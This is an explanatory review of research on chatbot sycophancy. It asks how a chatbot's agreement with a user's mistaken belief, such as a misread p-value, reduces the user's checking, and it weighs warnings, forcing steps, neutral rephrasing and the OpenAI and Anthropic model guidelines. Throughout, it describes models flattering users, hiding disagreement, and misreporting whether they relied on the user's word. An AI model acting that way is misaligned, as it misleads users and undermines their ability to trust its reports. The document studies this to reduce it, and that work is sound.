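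These differences are hard to interpret because there was no neutral group. In the live experiment, Cheng and colleagues told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified, whatever had happened. Some people who talked to the critical chatbot had presumably done nothing wrong. The one-point gap could come from agreement making people surer, criticism making them less sure, or both.

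Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral group because they found that people often took neutral replies as implicit approval. If people treat neutral replies about facts the same way, a chatbot that doesn't comment on the 3% reading of a p-value might reassure the user as much as one that agrees with it.

In a dispute, checking could mean asking a friend or the other person for their side of the story. The experiments measured people's willingness to make amends, but not whether they wanted to hear another account. The agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so they may have given people less reason to ask.

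### When agreement makes people suspicious

If users distrusted chatbots that agree too readily, they might check more, which would partly correct the problem. There is some evidence of such distrust. University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026) describes a study by Yuan Sun and Ting Wang, who varied how friendly a chatbot was and whether it adapted its opinions to the user's. The 224 participants found a friendly chatbot less authentic, and trusted it less, when it also agreed with them. Agreement from a less friendly chatbot made it seem more genuine and raised trust.

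The conversations were about self-driving cars, and Conlon and Schwardmann report that people's attitudes to the cars barely changed. As in the other experiments on trust, the main result concerns how people felt about the chatbot, not whether they checked what it told them.

In María Victoria Carro's *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), people who answered factual questions with a deliberately sycophantic chatbot trusted it less than others trusted ordinary ChatGPT. They could verify the sycophantic chatbot's answers and may have caught it agreeing with mistakes. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants also found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

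Cheng and colleagues found the opposite. In most of their comparisons, participants trusted the agreeable chatbot 6 to 9% more. But the other chatbot condemned the user, and participants may simply have disliked that. Together, the results suggest that people's trust in agreement depends on whether it looks like a considered judgement or flattery.

This is a risk for the p-value user, because a plain "Yes, that's right" followed by two competent sentences has none of the gushing tone that puts people on guard. A developer who removed the flattery but left the agreement might remove the only warning sign that users know how to recognise.

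People who know that agreement is a warning sign can still fail to notice it. One student in Bo and colleagues' study said that agreement made them "take things with a grain of salt" and that they would prefer a rude chatbot. Yet the same student noticed no difference between the two chatbots and blamed their own questions for the poor session with the agreeable one.

It is also uncertain whether people who are suspicious of a reply will check it against a source. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment with web searches, an effusively warm style had no detectable effect on how often people checked. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people trusted a reply less if they believed it came from an AI rather than a person, but it influenced their judgement just as much.

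### A study designed to observe verification

A project at the University of Vienna aims to observe what people do to verify an agreeable chatbot's answers. Pavlyk (2026), in *The "Double Bias" in Human-AI Interaction*, plans to give 20 to 24 people logic problems whose valid answers conflict with their beliefs about the world. Participants will discuss their initial reasoning with either a complimentary chatbot that agrees with them or a neutral one that challenges their errors. They will think aloud throughout so that the researcher can hear when they start to doubt an answer.

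Pavlyk expects people with the agreeable chatbot to verify less and to settle on wrong answers with high confidence. The project was still in its pilot phase when the abstract came out in June 2026, and no results seem to have appeared since.

The design addresses the right question and records what people think before the chatbot replies. As in the earlier experiments with syllogisms, though, participants can find the mistake by thinking again, without looking anything up. Explaining their reasoning aloud may also make people more careful than they would be alone. The second chatbot challenges errors, so the study compares agreement with correction rather than with having no chatbot.

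A study of this size can describe how people check, but it can't reliably measure how often they do. In the invented figures for people who hold the p-value belief, 40% check after a correction, 10% after agreement and 15% if they never ask a chatbot. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), an experiment would need about 32 people in each group to detect the gap between 40% and 10%, and nearly 700 in each to detect the gap between 15% and 10%.

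## Experiments on warnings, prompts and required steps

Designers have several ways to get people to check an answer they are inclined to accept. They can mark doubtful answers, require people to do something before accepting one, offer another opinion, or hide the user's view from the model. When a user holds a mistaken belief, the method has to work even if the AI agrees with it. None of the experiments on people described here seems to have recorded a participant's belief, had an AI endorse it when it was wrong, and then counted how often the participant checked, so applying their results to false confirmation takes some guesswork.

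### Doubt in words

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that few of them could answer unaided. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half the questions. Everyone could search the web. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person expression of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, the doubt was impersonal, as in "It's unclear, but it seems".

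Having access to the AI made a much bigger difference than how it worded its answers. Without the AI, people said they based 93% of their answers at least partly on their own web searches. With plain AI answers, they said this of only 19%. On the questions the AI got wrong, 65% of people's answers were right without it and 33% with it.

First-person doubt undid part of this. People in that group reported doing a search on 34% of the answers that included doubt and 23% of those that didn't. When the AI was wrong, they were right 52% of the time if its answer included doubt and 44% if it didn't. When the AI was right, doubt lowered their accuracy only from 92% to 89%. Impersonal doubt had weaker effects. First-person doubt also lowered people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5.

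A phrase like this can affect a user who agrees with the AI, because it doesn't depend on what the user thinks. But Kim, Liao and colleagues chose at random which answers would express doubt, whereas a real chatbot has to recognise when it should. A model that learned the 3% reading of a p-value from its training text may not register any uncertainty about it. The participants also mostly had no opinion of their own. Someone who already believes the 3% reading might be confident enough to disregard the chatbot's doubt.

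The exact wording of an answer greatly affects how much people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers 4% of the time when they opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 64% with "I believe it's" and 84% with "I'm pretty confident it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, so each may be based on only about 25 responses. Even so, a chatbot that wrote "I believe that's right" would probably not prompt many people to check a textbook.

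### Doubt in colours and diagrams

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people a similar task but showed the AI's uncertainty visually. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, and another saw uncertain words shaded red. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The fourth group saw no scores.

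The diagram reduced checking. People who saw it clicked the AI's links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no scores, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. One participant hadn't verified answers because the tool seemed to "summarize all key information". The diagram also rearranged the answer and added arguments, so the scores may not be the reason people checked less.

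The lost searches may not have mattered much. People with the diagram searched on 16% of the questions the AI got right and 34% of those it got wrong. The 34% matches the overall search rate for people who saw no scores, so the skipped searches were probably mostly unnecessary. People accepted 52% of wrong answers both with the diagram and without any scores. The link clicks are harder to interpret because the separate rates for right and wrong answers, 12% and 20%, are both below the overall 32%.

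Shading individual words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. The single score made people slightly less confident in their own answers but had no detectable effect on checking. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups.

All three formats appear whether or not the user agrees with the AI, but the scores come from the model, and models are often overconfident when they are wrong. The diagram might even make things worse for the p-value user, who could take a chart of arguments for the 3% reading, with a reassuring score beside each, as evidence that somebody has already checked it.

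### Disclaimers, sources and buttons

Most chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes. The notice stays on screen when the user and the chatbot agree, but it doesn't identify which answer to doubt.

In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026) showed 1,417 people in Germany AI search answers about the 2024 European elections and let them choose whether to verify them. The answers varied in accuracy, topic, disclaimers and cited sources. Neither disclaimers nor sources made people significantly more likely to choose to verify the answers, and highly credible sources made them less likely to.

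People were more likely to choose verification if they already doubted the information. Knor and colleagues conclude that verification is "driven more by preexisting doubt than by habitual critical engagement". This closely resembles selective checking, although the study measured what people said they would do. The finding suggests that a disclaimer won't help someone who has no doubt. A p-value user would learn of their mistake by reading the American Statistical Association's statement, but a link they never opened might even reassure them.

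Sources helped more in an experiment where people could open them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with AI answers, some of which included explanations or clickable sources. Sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, while explanations made them rely more on both. Sources and explanations also made people more confident in their answers and less likely to ask follow-up questions.

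People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or missing. Such a contradiction can alert a user even if the AI agrees with them. For example, if a chatbot endorses the 3% reading and then correctly defines a p-value, a careful reader might notice the contradiction. But the contradictions in this experiment arose naturally, so those answers may have seemed less reliable in other ways too.

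A verification button makes it easier to check an AI's answers. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar showed 477 people an AI assistant that spread misinformation. Some people had no verification feature, some only saw a sign of one, some could choose to use it and some had to use it. Using the feature made people find the information less credible. Because the assistant spread misinformation, the study doesn't show whether people would have kept their trust in correct answers.

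People who check selectively would presumably press an optional button mainly when an answer surprised them. A compulsory step would also apply when the AI agreed with them.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing functions are compulsory steps that make people think before they go on. According to Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

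Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three such steps. The 199 people in their analysis looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI suggested the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after waiting 30 seconds, pressing a button, or giving their own answer, which they could then change.

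| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Would like to use the system often (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Found the system complex (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing steps reduced overreliance by about a quarter, but people who used them still did much worse on questions the AI got wrong than people without AI. The steps did not change overall accuracy, and they made the system seem more complex. The fall in overreliance was statistically significant only among people who enjoy thinking hard. These people also liked the forcing steps less than the immediate suggestions.

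The three steps didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works best. Buçinca and colleagues expected deciding first to make people think about the AI's explanation "especially when the AI disagreed", because people would want to know why. If deciding first works that way, it will do little when the AI agrees.

The results fit this explanation. On the questions the AI got wrong, people picked the right ingredient 49% of the time without AI, but only 27% of the time with AI and a forcing step. The improvement from 8% to 27% could therefore have come entirely from people whose own answer was right and conflicted with the AI's. The results don't show that forcing helped anyone who made the same mistake as the AI.

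Deciding first still helps someone with only a vague idea of the answer, who might otherwise adopt the AI's answer without noticing any conflict. But the simulated AI couldn't see what participants had chosen. A chatbot user would need to write the answer down outside the chat, because typing it there can lead the model to agree. The p-value user has already decided on an answer and included it in the chat.

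### Questions about the AI's plan

Some AI tools now show the user a plan before carrying out a task. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues asked 214 people to review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Participants first rated how ready the work was. One group then had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to say what would happen if a key step changed or failed, a third did both, and a control group just pressed a button to continue. Everyone then rated the work again and gave written feedback.

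This design interrupts people with a question even if they have already accepted an answer. In that respect, it suits the problem of false confirmation better than most designs. But participants were judging the AI's work, not a belief of their own that the AI had endorsed.

People who had to identify an assumption missed errors least often, and those who answered the what-if question missed them most often. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. The questions caused no detectable increase in mental effort. Participants considered the what-if question more helpful than the assumption question, even though it helped them less in finding errors.

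A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to show the opposite. Its estimated odds of accurate feedback were 0.45 times as high in the assumptions group as in the control group, although the assumptions group was the most accurate in the unadjusted results. The adjusted analysis also shows people doing better on tasks with errors, while the unadjusted results show them doing worse. Both reversals would make sense if the adjusted analysis had accidentally counted inaccurate feedback as accurate. The assumptions question would then have roughly halved the odds of a misjudgement, but confirming this would require reanalysing the data.

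A question about assumptions might help the p-value user by reminding them that the calculation assumes the remedy does nothing, though it would help less if they had never known that.

### Second opinions

A second adviser can disagree with the user even if the first one agreed. How much this helps depends on whether the second adviser has already seen the answer.

In the yes-or-no model, a chatbot that hides half its disagreements agrees with the user on 87 of 100 questions, and the user is wrong on 11 of those. Suppose the user takes all 87 to a second chatbot, which is right 90% of the time, makes independent mistakes and is given only a neutral version of each question. It will contradict the user on about 10 of the 11 mistakes and 8 of the 76 right answers. By checking those 18 answers, the user reduces the uncaught mistakes to about one. If the user instead tells the second chatbot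 which answer they expect, and it also hides half its disagreements, it will contradict only about 5 of the 11 mistakes.

Real chatbots make many of the same mistakes, so a second one would catch fewer than this. A colleague can also disagree more easily when asked a neutral question, such as "What does a p-value of 0.03 mean?", than when told "The chatbot and I both think it's 3%."

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model's second opinion starts from the answer it is supposed to assess. Participants judged whether an AI had correctly extracted facts from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers they saw were wrong. Some participants had the full article, some the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and some a language model's explanation. The researchers had told the model to justify the answer, but it sometimes explained why a wrong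 answer was wrong.

People who read the model's explanations accepted more of the answers and missed more of the errors. Those who read the three paragraphs were about as accurate as those who had the full article, and they were faster. So a short passage from a source seems to help people check an answer more than another model's defence of it does. Checking was easier in this task than it often is, because the article always contained the correct answer. But a search for paragraphs matching the 3% reading might well return someone else's mistaken explanation of p-values.

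### Arguing the other side

A user can also ask the chatbot why its answer might be wrong. Microsoft (2024) reviewed about 50 papers on overreliance and listed AI self-critiques among the methods that help. A critique could be useful after the chatbot has agreed with the user, because it might include the objection that the first reply left out.

But users may seldom ask for one. Technion's *Who says that's true?* describes a study in which almost none of the participants challenged the chatbot they talked to or asked it for evidence. Users have the least reason to ask when the chatbot has just agreed with them.

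A chatbot instructed always to argue the other side would challenge users' beliefs without being asked. But because it would disagree with everyone, its disagreement wouldn't indicate a mistake, and only its reasons could help users find one. Users may not take those reasons seriously, since participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments considered disagreeable chatbots highly biased.

In *SWAY* (2026), sycophancy fell to nearly zero when models considered, before replying, what they would answer under the opposite assumption, whereas simply telling them not to be sycophantic could backfire. The first method directly changes only the model's answer, but it could still lead users to check more, because the model would disagree with mistaken users more often.

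### Questions that hide the user's view

Keeping the user's view from the model should have a similar effect. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 questions without clear answers, such as whether al dente pasta is better than soft pasta. They rewrote each question as ten statements that differed in certainty, point of view and whether they affirmed or denied the claim. Two AI models then graded the replies of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for signs of sycophancy, such as flattery and excessive agreement.

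Replies to questions showed almost no sycophancy. Replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher on the sycophancy scale, and the scores rose further when the user sounded more certain. Statements worded as "I believe" also produced more sycophancy than those worded as "the user believes".

Dubois and colleagues then tried turning statements into questions automatically. In one version, a model rewrote the user's statement as a question and a second model answered it. In the other, a single model did both steps. Both versions reduced sycophancy more than an instruction not to be sycophantic. The two-model version worked best, possibly because the single model could still see the original statement when it wrote its answer.

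The UK AI Security Institute's summary *Ask Don't Tell* advises users to ask "Is X true?" instead of writing "I believe X is true". It also acknowledges that the experiment used artificial prompts, single replies and topics without a clear factual answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that rewording stops models from endorsing factual mistakes, and it didn't involve any users.

For a factual question, it is probably safer not to mention the expected answer. "That's 3%, isn't it?" is a question but makes the user's view obvious. "Does it mean there's a 3% chance the remedy does nothing?" is more neutral, and "What does a p-value of 0.03 mean?" doesn't suggest an answer. In Bo and colleagues' pilot tests, the agreeable and corrective chatbots behaved much alike when people asked open questions. Users should probably leave out their reasons and credentials too. *Claim Framing as a Driver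 of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites work by Anagnostidis and Bulian in which explanations, the authority of a source and stated confidence all affected how easily a prompt swayed models.

Asking an open question takes the user almost no effort. It suits people who check only when the chatbot disagrees, because it gives the chatbot a chance to contradict them. In the yes-or-no model, if the chatbot that hides half its disagreements stopped hiding them, uncaught mistakes would fall from 11 to 2 per 100 questions, with no change in the user's checking habit.

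The disadvantage is that a chatbot that doesn't know what the user believes can't point out the mistake. It might correctly reply that, if the remedy did nothing, there would be a 3% chance of a result at least this extreme. A hurried user could see "3%" and "did nothing" in the same sentence and take the reply as confirmation of their belief. If the user then stated that belief in a follow-up message, the chatbot could address the mistake directly, and the user could compare its two answers.

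## Whether a model should mark disagreement more loudly than agreement

Hiding the user's view gives a chatbot the chance to disagree, but a developer still has to decide how the chatbot should present disagreement. A reply could open with a plain "No", or mention the problem in its third sentence, after a compliment. When the chatbot agrees, it could say only "Yes" or add a reason and a source. Many users check only what surprises them, so these choices affect what they check.

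A model marks agreement or disagreement when its wording or layout draws attention to whether the reply agrees with the user. It could mark disagreement, agreement, or both in the same way. It could also work out its answer without the user's view before marking anything.

### Marking disagreement

A user who skims a reply and misses the correction gets neither the right answer nor a reason to check. Chatbots often soften corrections, which makes them easier to miss. When users notice a conflict, at least some of them check. If all of that is true, a model should put its disagreement first and state it plainly.

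OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, seems to contain an accidental example of cushioning. A user asks for an opinion on a McFlurry haiku that lacks the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. The Spec faults a reply that only praises the poem. The reply it approves mentions the missing pattern halfway through the second of three complimentary paragraphs, and adds that this is "perfectly fine for a modern haiku". That seems right for this poem, but a user could easily miss a correction to the 3% figure placed there.

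There is little evidence on how much it matters whether a model softens its disagreement. In Naveed and Fain's email experiment, the mildly sycophantic chatbot was told to acknowledge the user's perspective before raising concerns, but its users expanded their drafts about as much as users of the ordinary chatbot, which had no such instruction.

One objection to marking disagreement more loudly is that people already react strongly to contradiction. In the symptom experiment by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, people gave up nearly half of the diagnoses that the AI contradicted, even though it only named another diagnosis and gave a short reason. So the argument for marking disagreement supports making it clear, but not emphasizing it further.

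An AI can also be wrong when it contradicts a user. That experiment doesn't show how often people gave up a right answer, but the yes-or-no model gives a rough idea of the risk. In its main example, a user who gives way whenever an honest chatbot disagrees gains 18 right answers per 100 questions and loses 8. An expert who is right 95% of the time would disagree with the same chatbot on 14 questions per 100. If the expert gave way each time, they would gain 4 or 5 right answers and lose 9 or 10.

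Emphasis that makes people defer to the model would therefore help the first user but harm the expert. "Check this before you use it" is a better warning than "you're wrong" because prompting people to check the claim would help both.

Frequent warnings also lead to alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to alerts because so many turn out not to matter. Doctors, for example, override most drug-safety alerts from hospital prescribing software. In the yes-or-no model, the ordinary user is wrong in about 69% of disagreements, the expert in 32%, and someone who is right 99% of the time in about 8%, so a loud warning that suits a beginner would soon annoy a specialist.

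### What an unmarked answer comes to mean

If a model flags only disagreement, users may start to read the absence of a flag as approval. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found this with fake news. When some false headlines carried a warning, people were more likely to believe the headlines that had no warning.

The inference can be perfectly rational. Suppose a reader thinks a headline is 50% likely to be true and that fact-checkers have examined 60% of all headlines, never make mistakes and put a warning on every false one they find. A true headline never gets a warning, and a false one escapes it 40% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a headline without a warning is now about 71% likely to be true. More generally, if fact-checkers examine a share c of headlines and misjudge a share e of those, the absence of a warning multiplies the odds of truth by

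(1 − ce) / (1 − c(1 − e))

This is above 1 whenever fact-checkers are right more often than wrong. If they also label the headlines they find to be true, a headline with no label is one they haven't examined, and the reader should still put its chance of being true at 50%.

In the first of two experiments, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, half the false headlines carried the label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". On a scale from 0 to 1, the label lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. Seeing the label on some headlines also raised the average rating of unlabeled false headlines from 0.220 to 0.229, and of true headlines from 0.530 to 0.542. These effects are tiny, but the increases were about a third as large as the decrease. Of the participants who were asked what a missing label meant, 21.5% said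 that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

The second experiment used a red "FALSE" stamp and asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. People who saw no stamps would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. Those who saw stamps on three-quarters of the false headlines would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped ones and 36.2% of the rest. A third group also saw "TRUE" stamps on three-quarters of the true headlines. In that group, the implied truth effect disappeared, and the odds of sharing an unstamped headline were about 20% lower than in the group that saw no stamps.

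The warnings still did more good than harm. Across false headlines with and without warnings, people would share about 21%, down from 29.8%. If both effects stayed the same size, warnings would increase the sharing of false headlines overall only if they covered less than about a third of them.

The warnings also reduced sharing of headlines that fitted people's politics, from 33.7% to 16.7%, compared with a fall from 26.0% to 14.7% for headlines that didn't fit. This suggests that people don't simply ignore a warning about something they would like to believe, which is encouraging for marking disagreement.

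Something similar could happen with a chatbot that flags only disagreement. It would matter most when the user's mistake is a premise of the request, as when the p-value user asks for two sentences to send to a manager. If the chatbot has flagged mistakes in earlier requests, a reply without a flag suggests that it found nothing wrong. The missing flag probably adds less when the chatbot explicitly says "Yes, that's right," because that already endorses the belief.

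The effect could be more harmful with a chatbot than with headlines. Pennycook and colleagues chose at random which false headlines went without a warning. A sycophantic model is more likely to leave out the flag when the user sounds certain, so the mistakes it leaves unflagged may be the ones the user is least likely to question. But the participants saw marked and unmarked headlines in one sitting, and the second experiment explained the stamps. A chatbot user would have to notice the pattern over weeks of conversations.

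Flags could still help users even if the implied truth effect is strong. Suppose 20 of a user's requests contain a mistake, the chatbot flags half of those, and the user acts on every flag but checks nothing else. Ten mistakes get through. To do as well without flags, the user would have to catch half of their mistakes by checking unprompted. Flags would therefore help people who rarely checked, but hurt people who used to look everything up and then began to rely on the flags.

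### Marking agreement

The mistakes that a selective checker misses are all hidden behind agreement, which suggests putting the prompt there.

Caveats on agreement are hard to make useful because agreement is so common. In the yes-or-no model, only 2 of an honest chatbot's 74 agreements are mistaken, too few to justify checking them all. If every agreement carried a caveat, the user would be right to ignore it, but would then also ignore it in the two cases where the chatbot was mistaken.

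If a model is very sycophantic, a caveat on every agreement would be good advice for its users, but a developer who knew about the problem would do better to fix the model.

A more practical version would mark only the agreements most likely to be wrong. Suppose the model marked 10 of the 74 agreements, including one of the two mistaken ones. A marked agreement would then have a 10% chance of being mistaken, enough to justify a two-minute check, while an unmarked one would have a chance below 2%. Ping and colleagues' medical tests suggest that developers could identify some of the risky topics in advance, since how often models endorsed a false claim depended much more on the question than on the model. The meaning of a p-value would be an obvious topic to include.

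Developers also hear from users who want fewer caveats. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reflected user feedback by reducing unnecessary caveats and other phrasing that can interrupt a conversation. A caveat about p-values might survive such a change if it were specific and rare, but a general reminder that the user and the chatbot could both be wrong probably wouldn't.

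### Marking both in the same way

The evidence for an answer doesn't depend on whether the user already believed it. If the model is equally confident in an answer whether it agrees or disagrees with the user, it should sound equally confident and give the same reasons and sources either way. Users could then learn what the model's expressions of confidence mean without having to allow for a tendency to please or correct them.

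OpenAI's Spec applies this principle to content. The factual parts of an answer to an objective question should not change with how the user phrases the question. A developer could test for equal marking by asking the model the same question twice, once as a user who believes the 3% reading and once as a user who believes the correct definition, then comparing the definitions, sources and expressions of doubt in the two replies.

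The objection to marking agreement and disagreement equally is that users read a reply less carefully when it agrees with them. Suppose both replies link to the American Statistical Association's statement, and 40% of users open the link when the reply contradicts them but only 10% when it agrees. Users would then check a quarter as often after agreement, even though both replies gave them the same link.

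If a chatbot is honest, it makes sense for users to check more after it disagrees with them than after it agrees, because they are much more likely to be wrong when it disagrees. Marking agreement and disagreement equally loudly is not enough when a chatbot's agreement is unreliable.

The same doubt can also matter more when a model agrees with the user than when it disagrees. If a model that is 85% sure contradicts the user, the contradiction alone may prompt the user to check, but if it agrees, its stated doubt may be the user's only reason to check. The Spec's rule of thumb is that a model should express uncertainty when this would, or should, influence what the user does. Following it could therefore mean expressing the same doubt more prominently when the model agrees.

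The Spec also tells models to express doubt in everyday phrases such as "I think" and "I believe", and to avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. Using "I believe" equally when agreeing and disagreeing would be fair, but the earlier experiment on wording suggests it wouldn't lead many people to check.

Giving reasons before the verdict might help more. A model that has to define a p-value before it says "yes" may give the correct definition, which contradicts the 3% reading. It might then correct itself before endorsing the mistake.

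### Answering without the user's view first

The user can't see how independent an agreement is, but the software can find out by asking the model a neutral version of the question. The chatbot should therefore form its answer before it sees the user's, and then tell the user what any agreement rests on. For the p-value question, this would take four steps:

1. The software rewrites "that's 3%, isn't it?" as "What does a p-value of 0.03 mean?"
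2. A copy of the model that hasn't seen the conversation answers the new question, preferably after opening a source.
3. The software compares this answer with the user's belief.
4. The reply states the answer, whether it matches the belief and where it came from.

Often a chatbot has only the user's word for a claim. If a user says that a sleep study had 80 participants and the chatbot can't access the study, it should use the number and say where it came from. A short phrase such as "going by your figure of 80" makes clear that the chatbot hasn't confirmed the number.

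The main objection is that a model may adopt the user's mistaken belief without detecting any disagreement to mark. The model produces its answer from text that includes the user's belief, so it may never produce a separate answer to compare with the user's. If someone asks such a model whether it relied on the user's word, it may incorrectly answer no.

That is a serious problem for any method that relies on the model to report its own sycophancy. The four steps avoid it by comparing two answers the model produced separately. The comparison takes more time and computing power, and it gets harder in a long conversation, where the user's belief may have shaped everything that came before. It also doesn't expose misconceptions the model shares with the user, unless the copy checks a reliable source.

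A label for independent agreement would work like the "TRUE" stamps in the headline experiment. Users could tell whether the chatbot had separate grounds for agreeing or had merely accepted their answer, so the absence of a warning would no longer suggest approval. But the label has to be truthful. The "TRUE" stamps raised people's willingness to share true headlines from 40.9% to 46.0%, and a false claim of independence would presumably make a mistaken "yes" more persuasive.

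### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to hold their position but not to disagree loudly. A model may sympathise with a user's view but shouldn't change its stance just to agree. In one example, a user begins, "So you know how the Earth is flat?" In the approved reply, the model says that some people believe this but scientists agree the Earth is roughly a sphere, and asks why the user brought it up. The Spec rejects a reply that opens by apologising and refusing to endorse the claim. If the user insists, the model should stand by the science and say that it isn't there to persuade them.

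The Spec also covers mistakes in text that a user asks the model to edit. In another example, someone asks for a small technical change to code that contains a possible bug. In a chat, the model should make the change and point out the bug without fixing it. If a developer has asked for only the modified code, because another program will use it, the model should leave the bug in without comment. By analogy, a chatbot that polishes the user's sentence about the p-value in a conversation should mention the error. The same model inside an email program that accepts only finished text might polish the sentence without commenting on the 3%.

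OpenAI has revised the Spec twice since then. According to its release notes, the August 2026 revision clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, and such a request contains one.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) treats sycophancy as a question of the user's wellbeing. It says Claude should avoid sycophancy and should not encourage people to rely on Claude when this isn't in their interest. Reliance is acceptable if it is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. The document also describes paternalism and moralizing as disrespectful. A summary by hugobowne, in *Claude's Constitution*, lists freedom from "epistemic cowardice" among the document's honesty principles, which rules out vague answers meant to avoid disagreement.

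Both companies want models to correct people without lecturing them, but they describe independent thinking differently. OpenAI tells models to assume users want to learn and find the truth, to raise a concern briefly, and then to respect the user's decision. Anthropic judges a person's reliance on a model by what that person would think of the habit. The p-value user would probably not endorse putting an unchecked "yes" into a report for work, but might be happy to rely on one in a pub quiz.

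Neither company's rule against sycophancy requires a model to say whether its agreement rests on separate grounds. Anthropic's measure of sycophancy in personal-guidance conversations has a similar gap. The description Willison quotes covers whether the model pushes back, maintains its positions, gives praise in proportion to merit and speaks frankly. A calm, unflattering "yes" to the 3% reading might not count as sycophantic by any of these criteria, especially if the classifier had learned the same misconception.

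Writing a rule down also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that OpenAI's Spec already prohibited sycophancy when the company released its sycophantic GPT-4o update. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as partly a target for future models. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4o followed the Spec 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Those figures cover the whole Spec, so they don't show how well either model handles a user's mistaken belief.

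### Replies to the p-value question

The table shows how a chatbot might reply to "that's 3%, isn't it?" under each approach, depending on whether it has learned the right definition or the popular misconception.

| | Model has the right definition | Model shares the misconception |
|---|---|---|
| Mark disagreement | "No, and please check this before it goes in your report. A p-value of 0.03 is not the chance that the remedy does nothing. It is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the remedy does nothing." | "Yes, that's right." |
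| Mark agreement | "Not quite. It's the chance of a result at least this extreme if the remedy does nothing." | "Yes, 3%. But people often get p-values wrong, and we could both be making the same mistake. The American Statistical Association's statement is worth a look." |
| Mark both alike | "It's the chance of a result at least this extreme if the remedy does nothing, so it isn't the chance that the remedy does nothing. I'm confident of this, and the American Statistical Association's statement explains it." | "It's the chance that the remedy does nothing, so yes, 3%. I'm confident of this, and the American Statistical Association's statement explains it." |
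| Answer first without the user's view | "I looked up the definition without using your figure, and it doesn't match. A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the remedy does nothing." | "I answered this without using your figure and also got 3%, but from memory. I haven't opened a source." |

When the model has the right definition, all four replies correct the user and differ mostly in emphasis. The first is the hardest to miss, and "Not quite" is the easiest to miss. A hurried user might take "Not quite" to mean that the 3% needs only a small adjustment.

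The differences matter more when the model makes the same mistake as the user. Marking disagreement then gives the user no warning, because the model doesn't disagree. Marking agreement gives the best prompt to check, provided the model lists p-values as a risky topic. With equal marking, the reply states the mistake confidently and cites a source that contradicts it, which helps only if the user opens the source. The last reply accurately states what its answer is based on, but a user who already believes the 3% reading may notice only that the chatbot got the same answer.

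A model can also be able to give the right definition and still agree with the user's wrong one. It would then probably give the plain "yes" under instructions to mark disagreement. Instructions to mark agreement might produce a caveat, and writing out the definition first might prevent the mistake. Only a separate answer to the neutral question reveals the disagreement without relying on the model to detect it.

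A chatbot could combine these approaches by forming its answer separately, stating any disagreement in the first sentence, and limiting its caveats about agreement to topics where people and models often make the same mistake.

### Users who want no friction

Many people use a chatbot because it is quick, and they know that it sometimes makes mistakes. They may reasonably prefer an occasional error to constant advice about checking. Adults often take this kind of risk, such as when they follow a recipe without comparing it with another. A model that keeps questioning their judgement wastes their time and can be condescending. Naveed and Fain's participants also rated the objective chatbot lower for respect, although its manner may partly explain this.

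But wanting fewer caveats is different from wanting false agreement. A user can decide that checking isn't worth two minutes, but that decision depends on how reliable the chatbot's "yes" normally is. If the chatbot agrees because the user already believes the claim, the user is taking a larger risk than they think. Most people who ask for short answers presumably still want to be told when their figure is wrong, and the chatbot can do that briefly.

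OpenAI's Model Spec lets users override the default rule against misleading them, but only through explicit instructions. A user could ask a chatbot to play an adviser who agrees with everything, but typing "that's 3%, isn't it?" is not such a request, however confident the user sounds.

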